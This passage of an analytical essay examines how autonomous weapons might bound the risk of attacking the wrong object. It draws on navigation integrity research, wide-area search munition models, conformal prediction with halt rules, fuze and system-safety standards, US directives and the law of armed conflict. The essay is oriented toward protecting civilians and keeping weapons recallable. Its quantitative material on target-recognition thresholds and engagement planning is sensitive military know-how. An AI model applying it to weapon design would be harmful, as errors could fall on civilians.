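In *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), Zhu, Meurer and Günther give reasons to expect worse results outside the test set. Software that finds features in images often makes systematic errors, sometimes in more than half of its measurements, and the errors change with the lighting at each point. The researchers conclude that satellite methods cannot be applied to cameras unchanged, because the exact structure of a satellite signal is known in advance and that of a camera image is not. At the time,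 they knew of no tool that could guarantee the integrity of a position computed by a neural network.

Recent work supplies some of the missing pieces. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) shows how to add calibrated uncertainties to a corner-finding network after training. *PASS* (2026) presents a landing simulator for developing integrity algorithms, in which engineers can introduce controlled errors and compare the marked runway features with their true positions. A simulator can show how a network fails in fog, but estimating the share of approaches that take place in such fog requires data from real flights.

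That share would be even harder to establish for a weapon. Airliners land on the same runways thousands of times a year, and their crews could report every misplaced corner, whereas a weapon's camera views most targets only once and nobody recovers it afterward.

### Matching a measurement to the wrong landmark

The runway check assumes that each mark belongs to the corner the network assigned it to. Robots that navigate by tree trunks or lamp posts cannot assume this, because their landmarks look alike. A robot may measure the distance to a post perfectly but match it to the wrong post on its map. This error is the closest equivalent to mistaken identity in navigation research. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, calls the matching step the most fragile part of many systems, since one wrong match can corrupt the whole position estimate.

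In *Integrity of Laser-Based Feature Extraction and Data Association*, Joerger, Jamoom and colleagues identified "mistaking one landmark for another" as a major safety risk and set out to calculate its probability. The calculation is possible because the map gives the distance between landmarks. Suppose a robot measures a post's position with a standard deviation of 1 m and matches the measurement to the nearest post on the map. It picks the wrong post only if the error carries the measurement past the midpoint between two posts.

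| Distance between posts | Chance of picking the wrong one |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 1 in 160 |
| 10 m | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 30 m | practically zero |

Arana, Joerger and Spenko (2018), in *Local Nearest Neighbor Integrity Risk Evaluation for Robot Navigation*, put this probability into an integrity risk:

risk ≤ 1 − P(every match so far was right) × [1 − P(error > alert limit, if every match was right)]

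The formula treats any wrong match as dangerous, whatever error it causes. It also covers every match since the start, so the risk builds up. A robot that scans ten times a second with a one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong match per scan reaches a risk of one in ten million after ten seconds.

They simulated a car-like robot with a laser scanner and a 1 m alert limit. While the landmarks were 30 m apart, the calculated risk stayed below one in ten million. When the spacing narrowed to 5 m in one direction, the calculation could no longer guarantee safety. More than a minute later, the robot's position estimate was off by about 5 m for about ten seconds, which suggests that the robot had mistaken one row of landmarks for the next. Its ordinary error estimate, three standard deviations, barely reached 1 m during that time. A halt trigger based on the ordinary estimate would have missed the failure,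 but one based on the risk calculation would have stopped the robot before it happened.

Such a trigger can also stop a robot that is navigating accurately. In *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization*, Joerger, Hassani and colleagues (2025) drove a small vehicle around a track with four cylinders as landmarks and an alert limit of 25 cm. Its estimated path stayed close to the true one, yet within three seconds the older calculation put the risk at 10%. Their new method also uses the direction in which a wrong match would shift the measurements, and it kept the calculated risk below 1 in 100,000 throughout. On a 130-second drive in traffic, past clusters of temporary construction posts, the new method's bound on the risk was again far lower than the old one's.

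Planners can also do the calculation beforehand. *Localization safety validation for autonomous robots* (Arana, Hafez and colleagues, 2020) computes the risk for a planned route under the worst combination of faults, so planners can reject a route through confusing landmarks before the robot sets out. They could check the route of a missile that navigates by features on the ground in the same way.

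All of these calculations need a map. Joerger, Hassani and colleagues derive their formula for the case where the sensor finds exactly the landmarks on the map, and rely on separate routines for other cases. The method gives the probability that the robot confused one post with another, but not the probability that an object it took for a post was a person standing still.

### Which weapon tasks share the runway's advantage

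The runway check can detect a wrongly marked corner because the corner won't match the measurements that surveyors made before the flight of the runway the aircraft expects to see. The check can fail if the network marks a different runway with the same dimensions. Suppose an airport has two identical parallel runways 400 m apart, and the network marks all four corners of the wrong one. The corners fit perfectly, so the residuals stay small and the protection level does not change, but the calculated position is 400 m off. An independent position, from an inertial system for example, would reveal the mistake if its own error were well under 200 m, half the distance between the runways.

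A weapon attacking a fixed building is in a similar situation. Storm Shadow's picture matching gives only a similarity score. If planners also had surveyed coordinates for the building's corners, the missile could calculate its position relative to the building and a protection level in meters.

A fixed target may look the same as the building next door. Suppose it is one of a row of identical apartment blocks 60 m apart. If the weapon's independent position has a standard deviation of 10 m, the chance that this position fits one particular neighbor better than the target is about 1 in 740. At 5 m, it is about one in a billion. The alert limit for identifying a fixed target is therefore half the distance to the nearest lookalike, here 30 m, and the weapon should continue only if the protection level of its independent position is below that limit. The rule would fail if the independent position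 came from counterfeit satellite signals, because an enemy could shift it by exactly 60 m.

Airports keep their runways visible, but a defender can change the scene by draping a net over a roof or painting a false edge that moves two corners at once, a case that four corners cannot cover. A picture alone also cannot establish an object's size, because a half-size decoy looks the same from half the distance, though an altimeter could expose it.

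| Weapon task | What planners can survey beforehand | What the geometry check could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Checking its own position against bridges or road junctions | Their map positions | A landmark that the weapon misread, or one that no longer exists |
| Hitting a chosen building | Its shape and location | A different building, if its shape or place differs enough |
| Finding an area to crash in safely | The area's outline | A wrong position, but not people who have since arrived |
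| Attacking a type of vehicle wherever it appears | The shape of that type | Marks that do not fit the shape |

The last task has only some of the runway's advantages. Engineers can measure a missile launcher as precisely as a runway, and if a network marked a launcher's wheels and tubes on a city bus, the points would probably not fit the launcher's dimensions. But nobody can say beforehand where the launcher should be, so engineers can't use a map to measure its distance from a lookalike or check the network's result against an independent position. A civilian truck built on the same chassis could fit the launcher's dimensions as well as the launcher itself does.

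## Bounding the risk of attacking the wrong object

Some weapons search for a type of vehicle instead of flying to a surveyed location. A wide-area search munition flies over an area, compares each object it detects with stored patterns, and attacks the first one it recognizes as a target. If it misidentifies an object, it attacks the wrong one, and because the attack destroys the munition, it cannot go on to find the real target.

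In the early 2000s, when several of these weapons were in development, US Air Force researchers calculated the probability that such a weapon attacks something that is not a target. A halt trigger for identity would have to limit this probability.

### The risk grows with the area searched

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplied two numbers to get a false attack rate:

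false attack rate = confusable objects per km² × chance that the recognizer accepts one

A confusable object is one that could fool the recognizer because it has a similar size or shape to the target. With 10 such objects per km² and a recognizer that accepts one in 1,000 of them, the rate is 0.01 false attacks per km². The chance of searching an area without a false attack then falls exponentially:

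P(no false attack) = e^(−rate × area)

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives formulas for the chance that a munition attacks something else before it reaches the target. The table applies them to one munition searching a 50 km² area containing a single target, with a recognizer that accepts 80% of real targets.

| False attacks per km² | Attacks the target | Attacks something else | Attacks nothing |
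|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 69% | 2% |

The false attack rate depends on the place as well as the sensor, so a manufacturer cannot list it in a datasheet. Jacques notes that it would be much lower when the target is a missile launcher in the desert than when it is a command van near a highway intersection. Engineers can measure the recognizer's errors by flying the sensor over test areas on an aircraft, but for each mission planners have to estimate how many objects the recognizer could mistake for the target.

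The formula provides one halt trigger, a limit on the area searched. If a commander accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false attack and the rate is 0.01 per km², the munition may search only 0.1 km². A sensor that views a strip 200 m wide covers that in 500 m of flight. To search all 50 km² at the same risk, the recognizer could mistake only one confusable object in 500,000 for a target. A weapon can easily track the area it has covered, but the limit is only as accurate as the estimate of how many confusable objects there are.

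Designers can also raise the score that the recognizer requires before it counts an object as a target. Kish and colleagues looked for the setting that would make a munition attack its target most often when its route passed about 25 false targets. With no cap on false attacks, the best setting accepted 72% of real targets, and the munition attacked its target in 54% of missions and something else in 32%. When the researchers capped false attacks at 20%, the best setting accepted 56% of real targets, and the munition attacked its target in 48% of missions.

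That loss is modest, but it grows steeply as the cap on the risk of attacking the wrong object tightens. With their formulas, a cap of 1 in 1,000 leaves a 0.4% chance per mission of attacking the target. This is because a real target in their sensor model is never more than 100 times as likely as a false one to pass, however strict the setting. They chose 100 as an example, and a better sensor would improve the result.

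Kish and colleagues also let the setting change during the flight, which improved the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4%. Without a cap, the best strategy was to become less selective over time and accept almost anything at the end. This makes sense if the only goal is to maximize hits, since a munition about to run out of fuel will be lost anyway, but it makes the weapon least selective just before it would otherwise have ended its flight without attacking.

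### Most accepted objects may not be targets

Suppose a recognizer accepts 95% of targets and 1% of everything else, and one object in 100 is a target. Among 10,000 objects, it accepts 95 of the 100 targets and 99 of the 9,900 other objects, so only 49% of the objects it accepts are targets. If half of the objects were targets, it would accept 4,750 targets and 50 others, raising that share to 99%.

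The general formula is

share of accepted objects that are real = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f the false recognition rate and b the share of objects that are targets, called the base rate. The solution that Kish and colleagues give for an area with many targets contains the same fraction. In their example, with one target for every ten false ones, 83% of attacks hit a real target.

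| Share of objects that are targets | Accepted objects that are real, at 1% false recognition | At 0.1% false recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |

If one object in 100 is a target, a recognizer that is wrong in half of its attacks still classifies 99% of all objects correctly. A test report that gives only its accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether to let it attack.

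The enemy also has some control over the base rate, because it can put a launcher on a busy road, where it is one vehicle among hundreds. The risk to civilians is therefore highest where there are the most civilians.

### Why there is no protection level for identity

A position error is tolerable as long as it stays within the alert limit. Mistaking a bus for a launcher has no acceptable degree, and a protection level cannot bound it because it is not an error of distance.

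Some identity errors are harmless, though. Jacques does not count a munition mistaking one permitted type of target for another as a false attack, so a commander could put all the permitted types into one class and ignore mistakes within it. A list of tolerable errors is the nearest equivalent to an alert limit, but a weapon cannot measure how close it is to making an error that is not on the list.

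Target identification also lacks the known geometry that lets a system check satellite ranges, runway corners or mapped landmarks against each other. Two pictures of an unknown vehicle may agree because it is a launcher, or because it is a truck that looks like a launcher from both angles.

Jacques calculated how much a second look helps. In his example, three kinds of non-target make up 60%, 10% and 30% of all non-targets, and the recognizer mistakes them for targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, or 10% on average. If one munition mistakes a non-target for a target, a second munition has a 14.5% chance of doing the same, because the first mistake makes it more likely that the object is of a confusing kind. Both munitions therefore misidentify 1.45% of non-targets, instead of the 1% that independent errors would give.

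That is still a large improvement on 10%, and Jacques found that confirmation could be worthwhile. He simulated two munitions on the same path, in terrain with 0.05 false attacks per km² and with warheads that destroy the target half the time. Requiring a second munition to confirm each target raised the chance of success from 14% to 38%. With a deadlier warhead and few false targets, the chance fell slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the pair missed more real targets. The simulation treated the two munitions' mistakes as independent, so it probably overstates the gain. Jacques advises planners to send munitions past the same object from different directions, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

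Repeated looks can also reduce the false recognition rate only so far. If one non-target in 1,000 is a lookalike that the recognizer misidentifies as a target from every angle, no number of looks will bring the rate below 1 in 1,000.

Aviation engineers justify the tiny error probabilities they claim partly by extending a curve from common small errors to rare large ones. This method doesn't work for identification, because a recognizer is either right or wrong about what an object is, so there are no small errors to start from. The recognizer's scores are not a reliable substitute, since neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) concludes for this reason that a safety monitor cannot use the raw scores to detect failures. Designers therefore have to count how often the recognizer is wrong.

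### Conformal prediction with a rule to halt

Conformal prediction turns a recognizer's scores into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It is the closest substitute for a protection level, with the size of the set playing the part of the distance. The designer chooses an error rate ε and then follows four steps:

1. Collect n example objects whose true identity is known and on which the network did not train. These are the calibration examples.
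2. Score how badly the true label fits each example. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For each new object, put into the set every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 examples and an error rate of 10%, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th-lowest score is 0.80, a label enters the set when the network gives it a probability of at least 20%. Under the halt rule, the weapon attacks only if the set contains the permitted class and nothing else.

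| Launcher | Truck | Bus | Set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 5% | 2% | launcher | attack |
| 70% | 28% | 2% | launcher, truck | halt |
| 10% | 85% | 5% | truck | do not attack |

If the threshold had been 0.50, a label would have needed a score of at least 50% to be included. An object scored 45%, 30% and 25% would then have produced an empty set, which also triggers a halt.

The guarantee is

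P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds because the score of a new object of the same kind as the examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. With 19 examples there are 20 possible ranks, so the new score ranks among the lowest 18 with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. The proof does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve or that the network is accurate. A network that scored at random would still meet the guarantee, but its sets would contain so many labels that the weapon would almost never attack.

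Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, analyzed the halt rule for a recognizer with two classes. They treat the two kinds of halt differently. A set with both labels means that the recognizer cannot tell the classes apart, while an empty set means that the object resembles neither of them. They also proved how often the accepted answers are wrong:

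error rate of accepted answers = (ε − share of empty sets) ÷ share of single-label sets

An empty set is always an error and a set with both labels never is, so all the remaining errors fall on the single-label sets. If ε is 5%, no set is empty and 80% of sets have one label, 6.25% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only half of the sets have one label, 10% are wrong. Halting more often at the same ε therefore raises the error rate of the accepted answers. To lower it, the designer has to choose a smaller ε. In one test on chemical data, the recognizer had to abstain in at least 60% of cases whatever ε was.

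*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a system that uses the same rule to check whether photographs meet passport standards. It accepts or rejects a photograph when the set has one label and asks for a new photograph when the set has two or none. As with a weapon, the designer chooses the error rate and has to accept the resulting number of halts. Taking a new photograph takes seconds, but a munition may have to circle over defended ground for another look.

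### An average over everything the weapon sees

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the guarantee as marginal, meaning it holds on average over all objects, but a weapon's critics care only about the objects it attacks.

Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 and the weapon attacks one in every 100 objects it sees. Among 100,000 objects, it makes 1,000 attacks, and the guarantee allows 100 sets without the true label. If all 100 errors are among the attacked objects, 10% of the attacks are wrong and the guarantee still holds. This worst case is plausible because most objects the weapon sees, such as ordinary cars, are easy to recognize and account for none of the permitted errors.

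A designer can improve on this by setting a separate threshold for each class, using only examples of that class. At most 1 in 1,000 non-targets would then get a set without their true label, so the weapon would attack at most 1 in 1,000 of them. The share of attacks that are wrong would still depend on how common targets are. With one target per 100 objects and 95% detection, about 9% of attacks would be wrong. Reducing that to 1 attack in 1,000 would require a false recognition rate of about 1 in 100,000.

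Even a guarantee for non-targets is only an average across different kinds of non-target. If one non-target in 2,000 is an ambulance, the weapon could attack every ambulance it meets and stay within the 1 in 1,000 limit. Ambulances would need their own class and threshold, and enough examples to set that threshold.

### How many examples it takes

With too few examples, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the method puts every label into the set and the weapon always halts. This is the right way to fail when data is lacking. Avoiding it takes at least 1/ε − 1 examples, which is 999 for an error rate ε of 1 in 1,000 and about 10 million for aviation's 1 in 10 million.

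Those numbers are minimums, because the guarantee also averages over the calibration examples that the designer might have collected. With 999 examples, the threshold is the highest score, and there is a 37% chance that the true error rate is worse than 1 in 1,000. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) distinguishes this average guarantee from a stricter one, which holds with a stated confidence for the examples actually used. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 examples, with the highest score still the threshold. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take the same number of error-free trials.

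| Permitted error rate | Fewest examples for a usable set | Error-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 10 million | about 30 million |

Researchers on radar recognition rely heavily on one public image collection, MSTAR, which the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still calls it a key benchmark after three decades. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), MSTAR has just over 8,000 images of targets in ten classes and 100 larger images of background.

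Using every target image for calibration, and none for training, would support an error rate of about 1 in 8,000 on average over the ten classes, or about 1 in 800 for each class. Aviation's rate would require 10 million examples, more than 1,200 times as many as the collection contains. The images are also not independent, since many show the same vehicle from different angles. The collection cannot supply a threshold for buses because it contains only military vehicles, all centered in the picture.

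Researchers already train recognizers on simulated radar images, which are cheap to produce. But if engineers set a threshold using these images, its guarantee applies only to simulated images. To show that the guarantee also holds for real images, they would need the real images that the simulated ones were meant to replace.

### Tests on aerial and radar images

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) tests the method with little data. The images are single frames from drone videos of seven kinds of scene, including fires, floods and traffic accidents. The study used 386 images for training, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing, and repeated the process 50 times, dividing the images differently each time.

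With the simplest score and a target of 90%, the sets contained the right label 89% to 91% of the time on average, depending on the network. In the worst of the 50 runs with the smallest network, they contained it 83% of the time. Chance would produce about that much spread with so few images, so this is not evidence against the method, but a designer with one small calibration set may end up with almost twice the intended error rate.

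The sets could include more labels when a picture was difficult. A plain picture of a fire got one label, while a traffic accident in fiery light got two, fire and traffic accident. At the 90% target, sets from the smallest network contained 1.75 labels on average, so the halt rule would probably have stopped a weapon for a large share of the images. At 80%, the average fell to 1.14 labels, but the sets missed the right answer almost one time in five. Every test image also belonged to one of the seven classes, although the video collection has 25 and a real drone would see all the others too.

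The British defense laboratory Dstl has tried a related method, conformal risk control, which can limit other kinds of error. *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* (2024) describes its use on software that finds objects in satellite and drone pictures. Copley, Finlay and Hiett limited the share of real objects that the software missed, because intelligence analysts usually consider misses the most serious mistake. They tried limits of 30% to 50% for the satellite pictures and 10% to 30% for the drone pictures.

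These limits are 100 to 500 times looser than 1 in 1,000, and they control the opposite error from the one that matters for a weapon. Copley and colleagues also found that the software scored some real objects close to zero, so an analyst would have to let in many false objects to include them. A weapon would keep the threshold high and miss those real objects, which is the safer mistake.

For radar, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, built prediction sets using only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. Their tests included objects outside the classes the network was trained on, where ordinary networks perform poorly. Al Hinai and Guida (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Ship Classification Using Contour Features in SAR Images*, proposed a simpler check for ships that measures how evenly the recognizer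 spreads its score over the possible classes. This can separate easy cases from hard ones, but it has no guaranteed error rate. Comparable tests on infrared images, which many missile seekers use, are hard to find.

### When the battlefield differs from the examples

The guarantee assumes that new objects come from the same source as the calibration examples. Ferreira and colleagues list the ways this assumption can fail. A sensor may develop a fault, or the weather may change. A familiar object, such as a truck, may look unfamiliar when overturned, or an object may belong to no class that the network knows. An opponent may alter an object on purpose.

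*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) compares several methods on images that differ from the calibration examples. In its fog tests, one method's sets contained the right label between about 40% and 80% of the time, depending on the test, while another method's stayed close to 90%. Such corrections usually work by making the sets larger, which for a weapon would turn wrong attacks into halts. But they need images from the new conditions, and a weapon that flies into fog halfway through its mission may have none. The weapon also cannot directly detect when its sets become less reliable, because checking them requires the true labels.

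An object of an unknown class is a worse problem, because no set can contain its true label. If the network has learned only launchers, tanks and trucks, the best outcome for a crane is an empty set or one with several labels. *Beyond Confidence* (2025), a study of perception in autonomous systems, adds a second threshold so that the system abstains when even the best label fits badly. This will catch a crane that fits every label badly, but not one that the network classifies as a launcher with high confidence. An "everything else" class would help only with the objects that engineers had thought to put in it.

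Deliberate changes are harder still, since an opponent can look for changes that make the network fail with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road to pass for lane markings. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that designers can prepare for this by altering the calibration images in the same way. The share of correct sets then stays within a chosen margin over a range of attack strengths. But the designer picks that range, and an opponent's attack may fall outside it.

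An enemy usually has more reason to hide a launcher than to make a bus look like one, so most deception would make the weapon halt, or attack a decoy without endangering anyone. Unknown objects, such as cranes and fairground rides, are therefore the greater worry for civilians, because they are not designed to keep a network from mistaking them for launchers.

### Where one wrong attack in a thousand is within reach

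The method works best with a modest error rate and a high base rate of targets. Suppose planners confine a munition to a stretch of desert where half of the vehicles are launchers. Engineers calibrate the recognizer on 3,000 recent images of other vehicles, taken by the same sensor over the same kind of ground. If the recognizer accepts 95% of launchers and 1 in 1,000 other vehicles, about one attack in 950 will be wrong. This is close to the 1 in 1,000 in Raytheon's proposal for weapon accuracy, and an armed force could afford to test the recognizer to this standard.

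Halts raise that figure a little. If halting on ambiguous sets cut the share of launchers attacked from 95% to 50%, while the weapon still attacked 1 in 1,000 other vehicles, one attack in 500 would be wrong. Designers therefore want as many single-label sets as possible at a given error rate. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a way to produce more of them without weakening the guarantee. Such improvements are limited because, in the words of *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026), the method "can certify but not overcome the limits of the underlying model".

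The sets are also useful when the trigger asks a person instead of stopping the weapon, provided the weapon has a working link and can wait for the answer. An operator who receives a picture with the possible labels "launcher" and "truck" knows which difference to look for, which is more helpful than a single label with a score of 70%.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that half of the vehicles are launchers. Planners would have to get that proportion from reconnaissance, and the weapon cannot confirm it with its own recognizer, whose errors are in doubt. If refugees drove into the area, so that only one vehicle in 100 was a launcher, about one attack in 11 would be against the wrong object, even though the network, the threshold and the guarantee had not changed.

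## Limits set by law, policy and weapon safety standards

A halt trigger needs an alert limit, a permitted risk and a deadline. ICAO sets these for airliners, and the FAA sets comparable limits for rockets, including at most one expected casualty in 10,000 launches. No regulator does the same for the mistakes an autonomous weapon makes on its way to a target. However, weapon engineers and armies do use several numerical limits, and the law of armed conflict contains duties to stop without numerical limits.

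### The fuze standard

A fuze sets off a weapon's explosive and must not do so in storage, on a truck or beside the crew. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an edition of the US design standard for fuzes, allows at most one fuze in a million to arm or explode before somebody deliberately starts the arming sequence. For shells, it allows at most one fuze in 10,000 to arm inside the barrel.

The one-in-a-million figure dates to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research center, according to slides published by NDIA, a US defense industry association. The participants wanted a reasonably good chance that nobody would die in firing the whole stockpile of an item. They calculated that if two independent safety features each failed once in 2,500 times, both would fail together less than once in five million times.

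The same reasoning could set an autonomous weapon's risk budget. If one shell in five million fails, an army has an 82% chance of firing a million shells without a failure. To have the same chance of firing 100,000 autonomous weapons without a wrong attack, it would need a wrong-attack rate of one in 500,000. That is 500 times stricter than the 1 in 1,000 in Raytheon's patent, and demonstrating it would take about 1.5 million error-free trials.

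The 1965 calculation also depends on the two features failing independently. If 1% of the failures in one feature also disabled the other, the combined rate would be

1/2,500 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/2,500) ≈ 1 in 240,000

which is more than four times the limit of one in a million. The standard therefore adds a rule about design. A fuze *MIL-STD-1316E* covers must not be susceptible to common-mode failures, and no single failure may arm it before or at the start of the arming sequence. Slides from NDIA (2024) describe the absence of such single failures as the main thing the probability calculation should show. They advise engineers to judge the design itself and rely less on inspection, which is sensible given how much the Precision Guidance Kit's reliability varied from batch to batch.

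These limits apply only until the weapon is far enough away that friendly forces no longer need protection from it, but a halt trigger operates mostly after that point.

### Hazard levels for whole systems

MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, covers any accidental harm from a weapon, vehicle or other system. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability. NDIA reproduces an older edition's example probabilities, which range from "frequent" (more than one in ten) to "improbable" (less than one in a million). The "remote" band runs from one in a thousand to one in a million, so two weapons with the same label could differ a thousandfold in how often they kill someone by accident.

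A risk rating does not forbid anything by itself. In the current edition, *MIL-STD-882E*, a remote chance of a death counts as a serious risk. A senior program official may accept a serious risk and a higher official may accept a high one, but an airline captain has no option to accept either.

The standard does not use probability as the main measure for software. LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools, quotes the standard's rule that software assessments "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", because failure rates for a software function cannot be estimated from historical data. Engineers instead consider how much control the software has and whether anyone could intervene. The more control the software has over something deadly, the more thoroughly they must analyze and test it.

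That reasoning suits programming mistakes better than it suits target recognizers, whose error rates engineers can measure on test images. Those rates may not hold on a battlefield, so the standard's caution still applies to the error rate in combat, which matters most.

### Distances for troops and grades for coordinates

The US services' field manual on supporting fire lists each weapon's risk-estimate distances for firing near friendly soldiers. At the 0.1% distance, a soldier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being incapacitated. The distance accounts for both the weapon's scatter and the reach of its fragments. It resembles an alert limit in reverse, because it sets how far the aim point must be from the people being protected. A ground commander may accept the risk and call for fire closer than that.

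Planners could calculate such distances for civilians, but they could not reuse the existing ones. The manual's criterion assumes a prone soldier in winter clothing and a helmet, and counts him as incapacitated if he cannot take part in an assault within five minutes. A child standing in a street is easier to injure, and many injuries that would not keep a soldier out of an assault would still be serious.

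The US military also grades target coordinates by the radius that contains the true location 90% of the time. The best grade is 6 m (20 ft) or less, and the fourth of the six grades runs from 31 m to 91 m. If the errors follow a bell curve and scatter equally in all directions, then

P(error > r) = 0.1^((r ÷ R)²)

where R is the 90% radius. With R at 6 m, one set of coordinates in 1,000 would be more than 10 m off, and one in ten million more than 16 m off. With R at 91 m, the error would exceed 60 m, the alert limit in the earlier example of the clinic, 37% of the time.

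The formula describes only measurement error, so coordinates of the wrong building can still receive the best grade. The grade is a measure of accuracy, like circular error probable (CEP).

| Limit | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Landing approach, LPV-200 | 2 in 10 million | Approaches with an error above 35 m vertically or 40 m horizontally and no warning within 6 seconds |
| Fuze before arming begins | 1 in 1 million | Fuzes that arm or explode |
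| Fuze inside a gun barrel | 1 in 10,000 | Fuzes that arm |
| "Improbable" hazard | Below 1 in 1 million | Accidents from one hazard over the life of an item |
| Risk-estimate distance | 1 in 1,000 | Incapacitation of one friendly soldier at that distance |
| Best grade of target coordinates | 6 m, 90% of the time | Errors in a measured location |

Only the first row comes with a deadline for a warning. None of the rows counts attacks on the wrong object.

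### The US duty to stop

The US Department of Defense's rule on stopping is in *DoDD 3000.09*, its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The first version (2012) required a system to complete an engagement within a time consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else end the engagement or seek further operator input. The version reissued in January 2023 adds geographic area and other operational constraints to the time limit. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, describes the core of the directive as unchanged.

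A weapon can check time and place by itself, unless spoofing has given it a false position. But if it misidentifies a bus as a launcher, it can attack the bus within the time and area limits, so those limits would not trigger a halt. Another part of the directive requires systems to be robust enough to minimize unintended engagements, but sets no numerical limit on them.

The limits a commander sets imply an accepted chance of attacking the wrong object, even if nobody calculates it. Suppose a munition searches at 50 m/s with a sensor that views a strip 200 m wide, over ground where it would make 0.01 false attacks per km². In ten minutes it covers 6 km², so a ten-minute limit accepts a chance of up to 6% of attacking the wrong object. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 would require a ten-second limit. A planning tool could show the commander this chance beside the time limit.

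The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, summarizes the memorandum's purpose as speeding up the use of AI in intelligence and war. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

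The memorandum calls for controllable systems, meaning ones that people can monitor and correct in operation. It also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. This clause seems aimed mainly at suppliers, and a government-approved halt trigger would not conflict with that aim. It is harder to prevent an adversary from disabling a system, because jamming can set off any trigger that responds to a missing signal. Officials who read the clause strictly could use it to argue against such triggers.

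Congress has considered more specific duties. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would require methods for intervention or termination, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House version was less specific, and Liang described the Senate provisions' path to becoming law as uncertain.

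The Senate draft's closest parallel to aviation practice is a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Satellite fault rates came from this kind of record. Keeping one requires monitoring the weapon after it enters service. In a review by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, three of ten officials leading military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once deployed, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

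Any thresholds the US military uses for certainty about a target may be in documents that are not public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon has not published. The revision refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The latest public edition is from 2018.

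### Doubt in the law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, sets the main international duties. The United States has not joined it, though it accepts many of the same rules. Four provisions bear directly on when a weapon should stop:

- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.

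- The same article requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

- Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

- Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

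The two presumptions work somewhat like a protection level, because a lack of evidence is a reason to stop. An attacker who cannot resolve a doubt about a house must not attack it, even if it does contain a headquarters.

The duty to cancel differs because it begins only when a fact "becomes apparent". A weapon without a sensor that can detect a crowd will never make one apparent, and a commander who sees the crowd on a drone feed cannot recall a Storm Shadow. The treaty also requires feasible precautions in choosing weapons, so a commander who has a recallable weapon available may have to choose it when people could arrive during the flight. That requirement gives the deadline a legal basis but does not set its length in seconds.

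The treaty also does not define how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt at all did, hardly any attack on a vehicle would be lawful. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment. If 91% of the objects a recognizer accepts are real targets, the remaining doubt is 9%, and neither text establishes whether that is substantial.

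### Whether to put a number on certainty

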